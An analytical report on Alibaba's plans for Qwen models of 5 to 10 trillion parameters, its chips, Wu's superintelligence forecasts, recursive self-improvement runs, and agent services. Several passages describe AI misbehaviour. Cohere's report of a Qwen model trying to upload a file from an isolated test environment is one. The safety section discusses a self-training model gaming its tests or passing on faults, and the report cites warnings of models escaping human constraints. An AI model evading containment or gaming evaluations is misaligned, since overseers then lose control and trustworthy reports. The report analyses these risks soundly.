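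The computer maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000 in China in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips. It is unclear whether anyone runs one at full size.

| Cluster | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Project Rainier | Nearly 500,000 | In operation since 2025 |
| xAI's Colossus | About 200,000 | In operation in 2025 |
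| Alibaba's platform of 2025 | 100,000 | Claimed by Alibaba |
| Alibaba's M890 cluster | Up to 100,000 | For rent; largest size in use unknown |
| Sugon's Dawning 8000 | 100,000 | Exhibited in July 2026 |
| Alibaba's V900 cluster | Up to 500,000 | Design limit |

Chip counts are a crude measure of a cluster's computing power because chips differ in speed. By the earlier estimates, 500,000 V900s would do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 250,000 to 900,000 Nvidia H100s. Rainier's Trainium2 chips, at Amazon's published speed of 1.3 petaFLOPS in FP8, would equal about 330,000 H100s. A full V900 cluster might therefore only match a system Amazon was already running in 2025.

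## The planned Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Alibaba has promised at least one language model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and most likely two generations of them, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5. It has not set a date for either. Its flagship Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, is about the same size as the model it replaced.

### One model or several

The Reuters report carried by Dunya News says Alibaba plans to train "a new" model of this size. The singular probably comes from translation. 澎湃新闻 uses the Chinese term 新模型, which can mean one new model or several, because Chinese nouns don't mark the plural.

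Alibaba's press release, distributed by Media OutReach Newswire, projects that the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 "model series" will scale up to 5 to 10 trillion parameters. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) adds 等, "and others", after the two names, which leaves room for further versions. ChinaTechNews reports that Wu named the models himself, but 北京商报 attributes the names and the parameter range to Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team.

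*AI能生成什么”转向“AI能交付什么* (庄, 2026) reports instead that an Alibaba researcher said models would grow to this size after Qwen 4.5. Taken literally, that means only Qwen 5 would be this large. The press release is better evidence because Alibaba wrote it, but it doesn't give a size for each series. Qwen 4.5 could have 5 trillion parameters and Qwen 5 could have 10, or both could stay near the bottom of the range. A ChinaTechNews subheading puts Qwen 5 at 10 trillion, which is more than the article's text supports.

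The press coverage also does not make clear whether Alibaba will publish the models' weights, another name for their parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify a model whose weights are published.

Wu said on 19 November that the Qwen team was already training its next generation of models, a statement that may bear on the schedule. Qwen4-Max had come out three days earlier, so he may have meant Qwen 4.5, though he gave no name or size. He also expected the pace of new models to become "more controllable" as computing capacity expands in 2027 and 2028, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). If a chip shortage makes the pace hard to control now, the largest models may have to wait for that expansion.

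### Qwen3.8-Max, the starting point

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026 and called it "second only" to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable widely released model (Feng, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, 2026). Users of Alibaba's Token Plan subscription and its Qoder coding tools could try the preview immediately. Two days later, TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) noted that Alibaba had not yet provided detailed benchmark results or described the architecture.

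The full release followed on 3 August. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) reported that the model uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time, about 4%, and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. It also reported that the model is about seven times the size of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had released in February. The planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters would be 2.1 to 4.2 times the size of Qwen3.8-Max, a proportionally smaller increase.

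By August, an outside test, Frontend Code Arena, had scored Qwen3.8-Max at 1,668 points for building user interfaces, 37 fewer than the best configuration of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time. If the scale works like chess ratings, as such arenas' scales usually do, Qwen3.8-Max would win about 45% of direct comparisons with Opus 5. The gap is small, but it puts a second Anthropic model ahead of Qwen, at least for this kind of work. IT168 reports that Qwen3.8-Max took first place in front-end programming after its release, which must refer to a later ranking or a narrower group of models, since SiliconANGLE's figures put it behind Opus 5.

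The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. An update raised Qwen3.8-Max's score from 40 to 45 by September. 李 writes that this put the model ahead of every Chinese rival, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 three days before the Qwen3.8 preview. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, a sixth more than Qwen3.8-Max, and Feng describes it as the largest open model in the world at that point. TechNode reported that demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's capacity within days, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. A model several times as large would need even more hardware for each customer, unless its designers kept the number of active parameters low.

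Liu said that within two months of its release, Qwen3.8-Max had brought in 8.5 times the revenue of the previous generation, and customers' token use had grown twelvefold. By those figures, revenue per token fell by more than a quarter.

### Qwen4-Max keeps the size and changes the design

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). The main part of the model again has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion, or 3%, at a time (Deutscher, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, 2026). Each token therefore takes about a quarter less arithmetic than in Qwen3.8-Max.

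Deutscher describes four changes or techniques in the design:

- **N-gram parameters.** An N-gram is a short run of tokens, such as "New York City". The model has 328 billion extra parameters that work like a cache: they store results it would otherwise have to calculate again each time a common run appears.
- **Residual channels.** In most language models, a shortcut carries information past each layer, so that corrections during training can reach the early layers without passing through all the later ones. Qwen4-Max has four such channels instead of one, with gates that control how much passes through.
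- **Gated DeltaNet.** In standard attention, the part of a model that relates the tokens of a text to one another, doubling the prompt quadruples the work. With Gated DeltaNet, which Nvidia researchers introduced, it only doubles.
- **QSA.** This mechanism skips the parts of a prompt that the model doesn't need for its answer.

Qwen4-Max has about 2.7 trillion parameters, including those in its N-gram tables. Alibaba hasn't said whether its figure of 5 to 10 trillion also includes such tables. A model looks up only a few table entries per token, so a company could use them to reach a high total with little extra computation.

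| Model | Presented | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Not given | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Alibaba promised to open them |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion N-gram | 71 billion | Closed |
| Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 | No date | 5 to 10 trillion | Not given | Not given |

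Alibaba's test results for Qwen4-Max are mixed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives scores from Alibaba's charts. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Kimi K3.1 reached 67.2 and Opus 5.5 reached 59.6, while Qwen4-Max got only 48.5. Terminal-Bench is closer than DeepSWE to what Wu wants from the larger models, which he said should complete "more complex, longer-horizon tasks".

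The gains in efficiency look more solid. The new model used up to 35% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max on an internal test of office work and up to 49% fewer on Terminal-Bench. If a task uses 35% fewer tokens and each token takes a quarter less arithmetic, the task needs about half as much computation. The average cost of a task on Alibaba's Work360 test fell further, from $4.43 to $1.67. If token use fell by at most 35%, lower prices must account for much of that drop. Customers pay $1.50 per million tokens they send and $4.50 per million the model generates.

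Stan contrasts the closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. The company plans to open smaller models that use the same technology. If it continues this policy, the models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters will probably be closed too. Alibaba has a commercial reason to close them, because rival cloud companies can host an open model without sharing their revenue with Alibaba.

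Closed weights also limit what outsiders can check. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere could run that test on its own machines, which it couldn't do with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba says that for Qwen4-Max it removed training data meant to improve skill at cyberattacks, kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

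### The arithmetic of 10 trillion parameters

The table shows how much memory the planned models would need and how many V900s, with 216 gigabytes each, it would take to hold them. The inference figures exclude the memory needed for users' text, and the training figures exclude the memory needed for intermediate results.

| Use | Storage per parameter | 5 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
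|---|---|---|---|
| Inference in MXFP4 | 4.25 bits | 2.7 terabytes, 13 chips | 5.3 terabytes, 25 chips |
| Inference at 8 bits | 8 bits | 5 terabytes, 24 chips | 10 terabytes, 47 chips |
| Inference at 16 bits | 16 bits | 10 terabytes, 47 chips | 20 terabytes, 93 chips |
| Training | 16 bytes | 80 terabytes, 371 chips | 160 terabytes, 741 chips |

Even the training state fits in one V900 supernode, so memory is not much of an obstacle. Wu said that M890 supernodes already run models of more than 2 trillion parameters, and that only "a handful of companies globally" have achieved this.

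The amount of computation is harder to estimate, because it depends on the number of active parameters. A common rule is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

The next estimates assume 50 trillion training tokens. This is a guess, but a plausible one for a later and larger model, since Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. If the model has 10 trillion parameters and uses the same share of them as Qwen3.8-Max, about 400 billion are active, and training takes 6 × 400 billion × 50 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Other assumptions give very different results.

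| Model | Active parameters | Operations for 50 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion, with Qwen3.8-Max's share (4%) | 396 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion, with Qwen4-Max's share (3%) | 296 billion | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| 5 trillion, with Qwen3.8-Max's share | 198 billion | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 10 trillion, with Qwen4-Max's number of active parameters | 71 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| For comparison: 2.4 trillion, like Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 2.9 × 10^25 |

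So a model with the 10 trillion parameters Alibaba has announced could take four times as much computation to train as one like Qwen3.8-Max, or a quarter less than that model. The fourth row is an extreme case, since the model would use only 0.7% of its parameters at a time, but the share fell from 4% to 3% in a single generation.

These figures all exclude reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards its successes. The model has to write out every attempt, often at great length, so this stage can add a lot to them.

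Training with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 26 days on 100,000 V900 chips, assuming each chip can reach 1.8 petaFLOPS in FP8, which is within the range of estimates above, and the job uses 30% of that. The time would double if the chip reached 0.9 petaFLOPS and halve if it reached 3.6. With 10,000 chips at 1.8 petaFLOPS, the job would take more than eight months.

Alibaba also wouldn't have to wait for the V900. On the same assumptions, 100,000 of the older M890s could complete the training run in about 77 days, and Alibaba says its M890 clusters can grow to that size. A single run of this kind would need far fewer than 500,000 V900s. Chips are still a constraint, because Alibaba also needs them to serve customers and run the many smaller experiments that come before a large training run. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that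 Chinese AI companies remain "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Serving the model could be the larger expense over time. A model with 400 billion active parameters does 5.6 times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen4-Max. If prices rose in proportion, a million output tokens would cost about $25 instead of $4.50. Customers would pay that only if the larger model used far fewer tokens per task or finished tasks that the smaller one couldn't.

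### What extra parameters buy

Researchers predict the benefit of size with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of many smaller training runs. The formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token. If a model gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*.

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

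loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69, represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but at a slowing rate.

The formula describes models without experts, but *N* can stand for the active parameters as a crude approximation. With 50 trillion tokens, increasing the active parameters from 95 billion to 396 billion reduces the loss from about 1.825 to 1.796. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 16.1% to 16.6%, a small gain for four times the computation. The estimate also goes far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens.

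Small gains can matter more in long tasks. If an agent has to get 1,000 steps right in a row and has a 99.9% chance of success at each, it finishes 37% of the time. At 99.95%, it finishes 61%. Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting how much a lower loss reduces failed steps, so this example only illustrates why Alibaba might want a larger model for long tasks.

The crude approximation also leaves out the benefit of inactive experts, which let a model store more knowledge without more arithmetic per token. Moonshot measured this benefit for an earlier model in its *Kimi K2* report (2025) by comparing models with different ratios of total experts to active ones. To reach the same loss, a model with a ratio of 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than one with a ratio of 8, but only 1.15 times less than one with a ratio of 32. Moonshot stopped at 48 because a higher ratio would have made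 the system more complicated to run.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, found a larger benefit in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), where they compared models with and without experts. They trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched an ordinary model of 6.1 billion, using about a seventh of the computation. They also found that the advantage grows with computation, which is encouraging for very large models. But their largest model had 28 billion parameters, and 10 trillion is more than 350 times that.

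Inactive experts don't improve every skill equally. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., Apple, 2025) compared models that had reached the same loss with different shares of active parameters. They did about equally well on most tasks, but those with a larger active share were better at reading comprehension, probably because it depends on computation per token, whereas recalling facts depends more on how much the model can store. If the same holds at 10 trillion parameters, a model that kept Qwen4-Max's 71 billion active parameters would gain mostly in knowledge, and less in the kind of work Wu describes.

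### Progress without extra size

Alibaba has recently improved its models without making them much larger. Qwen4-Max has the same 2.4 trillion parameters in its main part as Qwen3.8-Max and uses fewer of them, yet it scored higher on Alibaba's internal test. The update that took Qwen3.8-Max from 40 to 45 points relied on further training and didn't change the model's name or, as far as is known, its size. IT168 also reports that Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model on which Alibaba tried out the Qwen 4 architecture, cut training costs by nearly 90%. IT168 doesn't make clear which model this compares with, so some of the saving may come from the smaller size.

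Other Chinese companies are also relying less on size. Global Times reports that Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and, by Zhipu's own figures, improved its coding by 50%, mainly through later stages of training. Tencent's Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters in total and Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview has 280 billion, about a tenth as many as Qwen4-Max. These are cheaper models for everyday use, so they are evidence of where much of the demand is but not of what the best possible model would look like.

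The larger Qwen models could still be worthwhile, because a better architecture also makes large models cheaper to train, and a company that has already found the improvement can then add size. But the evidence shows that a count of 10 trillion parameters is a poor predictor of quality. The amount and quality of the training data, the number of active parameters and the post-training could each matter more, and Alibaba hasn't announced plans for any of them in comparable detail.

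A very large model can also be worth training even if few customers use it directly. Its developer can have it write answers to millions of questions and train smaller, cheaper models on the answers. This method, called distillation, is common when a company owns both models.

### Anthropic's accusation

Distillation causes disputes when the larger model belongs to someone else. ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. The US government has separately accused Alibaba and DeepSeek of illicitly accessing American models, a charge the Chinese government rejects as groundless.

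A company could do this without the other model's parameters. It could open accounts, send the model many difficult tasks, and save the answers. For programming tasks, it could run the code and keep only the solutions that work. Then it would train its own model to write similar answers. This would skip much of the expensive trial and error by which the first model learned to solve such tasks, although the company would still have to train a capable base model first.

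Outsiders are unlikely to settle the matter by examining Qwen. A model that sounds like Claude, or even calls itself Claude, may have learned to do so from the many Claude answers published on the web. Account records, payment details and patterns in the questions are stronger evidence, and Anthropic holds most of it. Anthropic also competes with Alibaba for customers, which is a reason to want the evidence made public before accepting the accusation in full.

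Anthropic made the accusation before Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max in July, so it can't have been a response to that model or to Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba could have trained either of them on any answers it had collected by then. If the accusation is true, some of Qwen's recent progress came from Claude, and the test scores overstate what Alibaba's own methods achieved. Alibaba would also have more to lose if Anthropic got better at blocking accounts used to collect Claude's answers. A 10-trillion-parameter model of its own would then partly replace Claude as a source for distilling its smaller models.

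## Superintelligence and self-improving models in Wu's speech

Wu made superintelligence Alibaba's goal at the 2025 conference, where he described three stages leading to it. In 2026 he kept the goal but talked mostly about the amount of thinking that machines will do. He also claimed progress on recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which a model finds its own weaknesses and runs experiments to fix them. Alibaba's results suggest that Qwen can do a lot of research work unattended, but they don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier, which Wu's route to superintelligence requires.

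### What Wu means by superintelligence

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the full text of the 2025 speech, in which Wu defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, whose purpose is to free people from 80% of routine work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would surpass human cognition and improve itself. He expected it to solve problems in medicine, materials, energy, climate and interstellar travel.

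In the first of Wu's three stages, models learn from text that people have written. In the second, where he placed the industry, they assist people by breaking down tasks, using tools and writing code. In the third, "self-iteration", they surpass people.

Wu set two conditions for the third stage. The first is access to raw data from the physical world. A carmaker's chief executive plans next year's model from customer surveys, and an AI given the same surveys has only second-hand information. Wu argued that an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car than any human team. The second condition is self-learning, in which models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data and upgrade their own architecture. Every interaction would adjust the model slightly, and after countless rounds the result would be an early form of ASI.

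Wu gave no test for deciding when a system has reached ASI. His definition has two parts, and a system could meet either one alone. For example, a model might outperform every human expert but still need engineers to improve it. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) notes that his roadmap resembles Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. But Wu's stages only describe what AI does, while DeepMind ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform, which outsiders can try to measure.

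Wu has used the term "AGI" loosely. In September 2025 he said AGI appeared inevitable. By November, six weeks later, he was calling it a present reality, according to zhangxinyue (2025). If the measure is freeing people from 80% of routine work, AGI had not arrived by then.

The 2025 speech was still the first time a major Chinese company had seriously promoted superintelligence, according to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025). Chinese technology leaders had mostly talked about practical uses, and many had avoided grand visions since 2020, when the authorities stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. Investors liked the new tone, or at least the spending plans that came with it. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day, KrASIA reports.

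By 2026 Wu had shifted his emphasis to quantity. 北京商报 contrasts his 2025 claim that AI would go beyond AGI to ASI with his new claim that intelligence is becoming a commodity supplied at scale. Neither claim implies the other. Enough machines could do a thousand times humanity's thinking without any of them being smarter than a person, and a single superintelligent system might do very little thinking in total.

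### The thousandfold forecast

According to Yicai Global, Wu said that machines already do 99.9% of physical work but less than 3% of thinking. He predicted that human thinking will keep growing, but that machine thinking will grow much faster, until machines do 99.9% of that too. Machines would then do 999 times as much thinking as people, so this is the same forecast as his "1,000 times".

Reports differ slightly on the starting point. Alibaba's release, carried by Media OutReach Newswire, puts machine thinking at less than 3% of human thinking. To reach 1,000 times human thinking, it would have to grow about 33,000-fold (1,000 ÷ 0.03). Yicai Global gives the 3% as a share of total human and machine thinking, which leaves people with 97% and makes the increase about 32,000-fold. Both increases are minimums, because the share is "less than" 3% and human thinking may also grow. If human thinking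 doubled, the increase would have to be about 67,000-fold.

The figure for physical work is about right. A manual worker can sustain about 75 watts for eight hours, which averages 25 watts over a day. A billion such workers would supply 25 gigawatts. The world consumes energy at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts, so on that basis machines do 99.9% of the work. If only a fifth of the energy becomes motion, their share is still 99.4%.

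Alibaba hasn't explained how it measured thinking, so nobody can check that figure in the same way. 钛媒体's *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026) makes this objection and calls the forecast a strategic assumption about the size of the market.

Wu's 3% can be roughly checked by counting tokens, though tokens are a poor measure of thought. Qwen4-Max needs up to 49% fewer of them than Qwen3.8-Max for the same kind of task, so the better model would count as thinking less. If a person's inner speech runs at 200 tokens a minute for 16 waking hours, that is 192,000 tokens a day, or about 1.6 quadrillion for 8.2 billion people, and 3% of that is 47 trillion. The insurer Ping An alone uses more than 300 billion tokens a day, according to 钛媒体. The world's machines would match Wu's 3% if they produced about 160 times that amount, which seems possible.

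The comparison could instead use operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power commonly range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. At the low end, 1.4 million V900s running at 1.8 petaFLOPS, one of the estimates above, would match the combined computing power of 3% of humanity's brains. At the high end, it would take 14 billion V900s. So "less than 3%" could be far too high or far too low.

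Wu gave no date for reaching the thousandfold level, which would require a 33,000-fold rise, or about 15 doublings. In 2025 he said that token consumption was doubling every two to three months. At that pace, the rise would take about three or four years; at one doubling a year, it would take 15. Even if new data centres raised the power used by the world's AI computing sites to 30 times today's level, each watt would still have to produce 1,100 times as much thinking.

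### How far the engine analogy goes

Wu compares machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, so the history of steam is a fair test of his forecast. 钛媒体 cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's figures for Britain. In 1760, steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower, 5.9% of the total from wind, water and steam. By 1870, they supplied 2.06 million horsepower, almost 90% of the total.

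Steam power therefore grew about 400-fold in 110 years, and its share rose from a small minority to nearly all of the total. By the same figures, wind and water power nearly tripled over that period, from about 80,000 horsepower to 230,000. This supports Wu's view that human thinking could keep growing even as its share falls sharply.

History gives less reason to expect fast change. Steam power doubled about every 13 years, and 15 doublings at that rate would take 190 years. Electricity was also slow to change factories. The economic historian Paul David found that early factory owners replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, which barely improved productivity. The gains came later, when each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the building. AI may spread much faster, since a company can rent a model without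 rebuilding anything. But someone still has to connect it to the company's contracts, accounts and approvals, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

Wu uses this history when he compares AI coding to the light bulb, an early use of electricity that came before more important ones. Today's tools mostly do existing work faster. If a programmer finishes an eight-hour project in two hours, the amount of work hasn't grown. A thousandfold rise requires new kinds of work, such as his example of a million agents studying rare diseases for long periods.

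The analogy is weakest on the value of the output. A pump that lifts twice as much water from a mine does twice as much useful work, but two million agents that repeat the same wrong idea about a disease help patients no more than one would. Even good ideas need laboratories and clinical trials, which may not get faster just because ideas become easier to produce. According to Chan, Wu granted that "machine intelligence today is not a substitute for human intelligence".

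### The cycle that Qwen ran

The Qwen team has made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, Wu said in the speech, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News. As 李 describes the cycle, the model uses real feedback to find its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds data and evaluates the results. An invented example shows how one round might go:

1. The model reviews tasks it has failed and notices that it often miscounts the days between two dates.
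2. It designs an experiment with two small test models, one trained on extra date problems and the other on the same amount of ordinary text.
3. It writes thousands of date problems and checks the answers with a short program.
4. It trains both test models and compares them, on dates and on unrelated tasks.
5. If the first one wins without getting worse elsewhere, the new data goes into the main model's training. If not, the model looks for the error and tries again.

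Alibaba's release says that Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 such cycles in a month of fully automated runs. 李 reports "zero" human participation and calls the 33 cycles "effective", so others may have failed. The updated model's Artificial Analysis score rose from 40 to 45.

That score is better evidence than an internal test because an outside firm produced it. But Alibaba credits the gain to autonomous training and post-training techniques together, so the 33 cycles could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the five points. In the release, Alibaba doesn't say how much computing power the runs used, or what Qwen's engineers could have achieved with the same chips in the same month.

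It also gives only the first and last scores, so even if the cycles produced all five points, readers can't tell whether the gains grew or shrank from one cycle to the next. In a truly recursive process, a better model should be better at improving itself. If *r* is the ratio of each cycle's gain to the previous one, progress fades when *r* is below 1, as the easy improvements run out, and accelerates when *r* is above 1. The table shows what another 33 cycles would add if *r* stayed constant.

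| Value of *r* | Gain in the first 33 cycles | Gain in the next 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 points | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1.05 | 5 points | 25 points |

All three cases fit the published result. The first is a useful way to refine a model, while the last could be the start of what Wu in 2025 called the "singularity". It would help to know the score after each cycle, and whether the original model ran every cycle or the improved model ran the later ones.

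Alibaba reported two other experiments with clearer measures. In one, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the inference software for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, to an unfamiliar T-Head chip and raised throughput by 96%, 李 writes. In the other, it worked for more than 60 hours on a bus module, which carries data between parts of a chip. It used chip design software more than 10,000 times and cut the module's area by 42% without reducing performance, according to the release.

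These results are easier to believe because a program can measure speed and area directly. But they apply to only one module. If that module takes up 5% of a chip, shrinking it by 42% saves about 2% of the chip's area. Alibaba hasn't said what design it used as the baseline, and a weak one would make the gain look large. 钛媒体 says the results need more outside verification.

### Faster research and unaided improvement

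A model can greatly speed up AI research even if it can't improve itself without human help. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for designing and coding experiments and six for running them. A model that does the first part ten times as fast cuts the total to 6.4 weeks, which makes the project about 1.6 times as fast, and people can still choose the questions and judge the answers. Beyond that point, the supply of chips limits the speed of research, and Alibaba is short of chips.

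The best measurement of this kind of help comes from outside Alibaba. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared the models with 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, so it needs roughly 43 hours of chip time where the best expert needs 100. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

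*TasteVal* includes the human comparison that Alibaba's account lacks. It also keeps the coding agent the same, which separates good judgment from fast programming. It makes Alibaba's claim more plausible, since a model that picks experiments better than experts could run a useful cycle alone. But it doesn't test whether a model that improves itself also gets better at making the next improvement.

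虎嗅's *AI 自我改进的底层逻辑* (2026), an opinion piece from August, sorts AI self-improvement into four levels by how little people are involved. It argues that AI has reached only the first two, with people still setting the goals and accepting or rejecting the results. Alibaba's claim of "zero participation" doesn't clearly refute this, because people chose the goal, supplied the chips and the starting model, and presumably decided whether to release the update.

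The piece also argues that full self-improvement is impossible. A model's grade of its own work can't be trusted, and if people do the grading, the process is no longer autonomous. A second model could do it, but something would have to check that model too, and so on without end. This argument is too broad, because a program can test whether code runs, whether a proof is valid or whether a chip module got smaller without a person or a trusted model. The objection has more force for goals such as good advice or sound judgment, which no simple program can score.

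It also argues that processing data can't create new information, so a model trained on its own output must decay. In an Oxford experiment it cites, models trained on one another's output produced nonsense after nine generations. But Alibaba describes a cycle that validates its data and uses feedback from outside the model. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself, because the rules determine which games it won. The quality of the feedback limits such a system, which is presumably why Wu emphasized raw data from the physical world so strongly.

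The same piece reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has compared self-improving AI to the use of steam engines to build new steam engines. The comparison fits AI that speeds up human research better than AI that improves itself unaided. Steam could drive the tools in an engine workshop, but James Watt had to think of the separate condenser, which cut coal use by about two thirds.

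### Amodei's call to slow down

Alibaba made these announcements while some American AI leaders were calling for an overall slowdown and warning that China's development of AI threatens the United States. Chan reports that these leaders included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Wu's speech ran counter to Amodei's position, though Chan, Reuters and Yicai Global do not report that he answered Amodei by name. Wu said Alibaba was "mobilizing every resource" to meet demand and named a shortage of parts as the limit. He ended by saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become."

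Their real difference is over that last claim, which is true if AI reliably does what people want. If it doesn't, a more powerful AI could leave people with less control. In 2025 Wu asked how people would live alongside something more intelligent than themselves, and said he was optimistic. He pictured everyone with the equivalent of 100 GPUs working for them. He didn't explain how people would keep control of a system that upgrades its own architecture.

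The case for slowing down depends partly on the unknown *r*. If self-improvement fades after a few dozen cycles, developers have time to test each model, and a slowdown is less useful. If it accelerates, they need to do the testing before it starts. Amodei's position is also hard to put into practice, because a slowdown limited to American companies would let Alibaba catch up. Alibaba has little reason to accept a general slowdown that would preserve Anthropic's lead, especially when the request comes from a competitor that accuses it of copying Claude.

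### Safety at Alibaba and official warnings

The safety measures Alibaba has described for Qwen4-Max, such as removing training data that teaches cyberattacks, mostly address misuse by people. A month-long unattended run has other risks, because the model chooses its own training data and judges the results. It could raise its score without becoming more capable by writing practice questions that resemble the test, or pass its faults on to its successor. Developers can reduce these risks with hidden tests, a closed network and a person who approves each change to the training data, though requiring that approval would end the "zero participation" by people. Alibaba's release doesn't mention limits on what Qwen3.8-Max could do during the run.

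Cohere reported that the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file out of an isolated test environment, which gives some reason to ask how Qwen3.8-Max behaved in training. One incident is weak evidence about the larger model, but an unattended training run needs safeguards to contain this sort of behaviour.

Chinese official language on AI risk became noticeably stronger in the second half of 2026. In July, Xi Jinping gave a rare speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he attended in person for the first time. He asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" In *Forum*, a discussion published by Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati interprets the speech as a vision of people learning to collaborate with machine intelligence, which is similar to Wu's view.

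In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, went much further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). An intelligence explosion happens if *r* stays above 1 for long enough. In 2025, Wu had welcomed that prospect as the moment when humanity would press the "accelerator".

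China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training, the standards could apply to models like Qwen while they are being trained, before anyone uses them.

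## Services and processors for AI agents

Agents were the central theme of the 2026 Apsara Conference, according to Yicai Global. Alibaba announced a platform for businesses to run agents, another for phone makers, and a series of server processors for the ordinary computing that agents do between calls to a model. The business platform had customers by October, but the first processors are not due until the third quarter of 2027.

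### What Alibaba launched

Alibaba Cloud sells access to AI models through Bailian, which it calls Model Studio abroad. Unity China uses Qwen and third-party models from Bailian in a tool that helps game developers understand and debug code, according to Alibaba Cloud (2026), and the Indonesian delivery company Lion Parcel uses a Qwen model to read financial documents.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that passes the model's instructions to tools, returns the results and tracks the task. Alibaba's "agentic cloud" has three layers: models, harness and context (the data and memory an agent uses).

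| Service | What it does | Intended users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Builds, runs and monitors agents | Companies' technical teams | Launched at the conference |
| Agent Studio | Runs agents on Bailian, with tools, search and memory | Businesses | Launched in August |
| Smart Studio | Lets a company sell access to models under its own brand | International businesses | Launched on 23 September |
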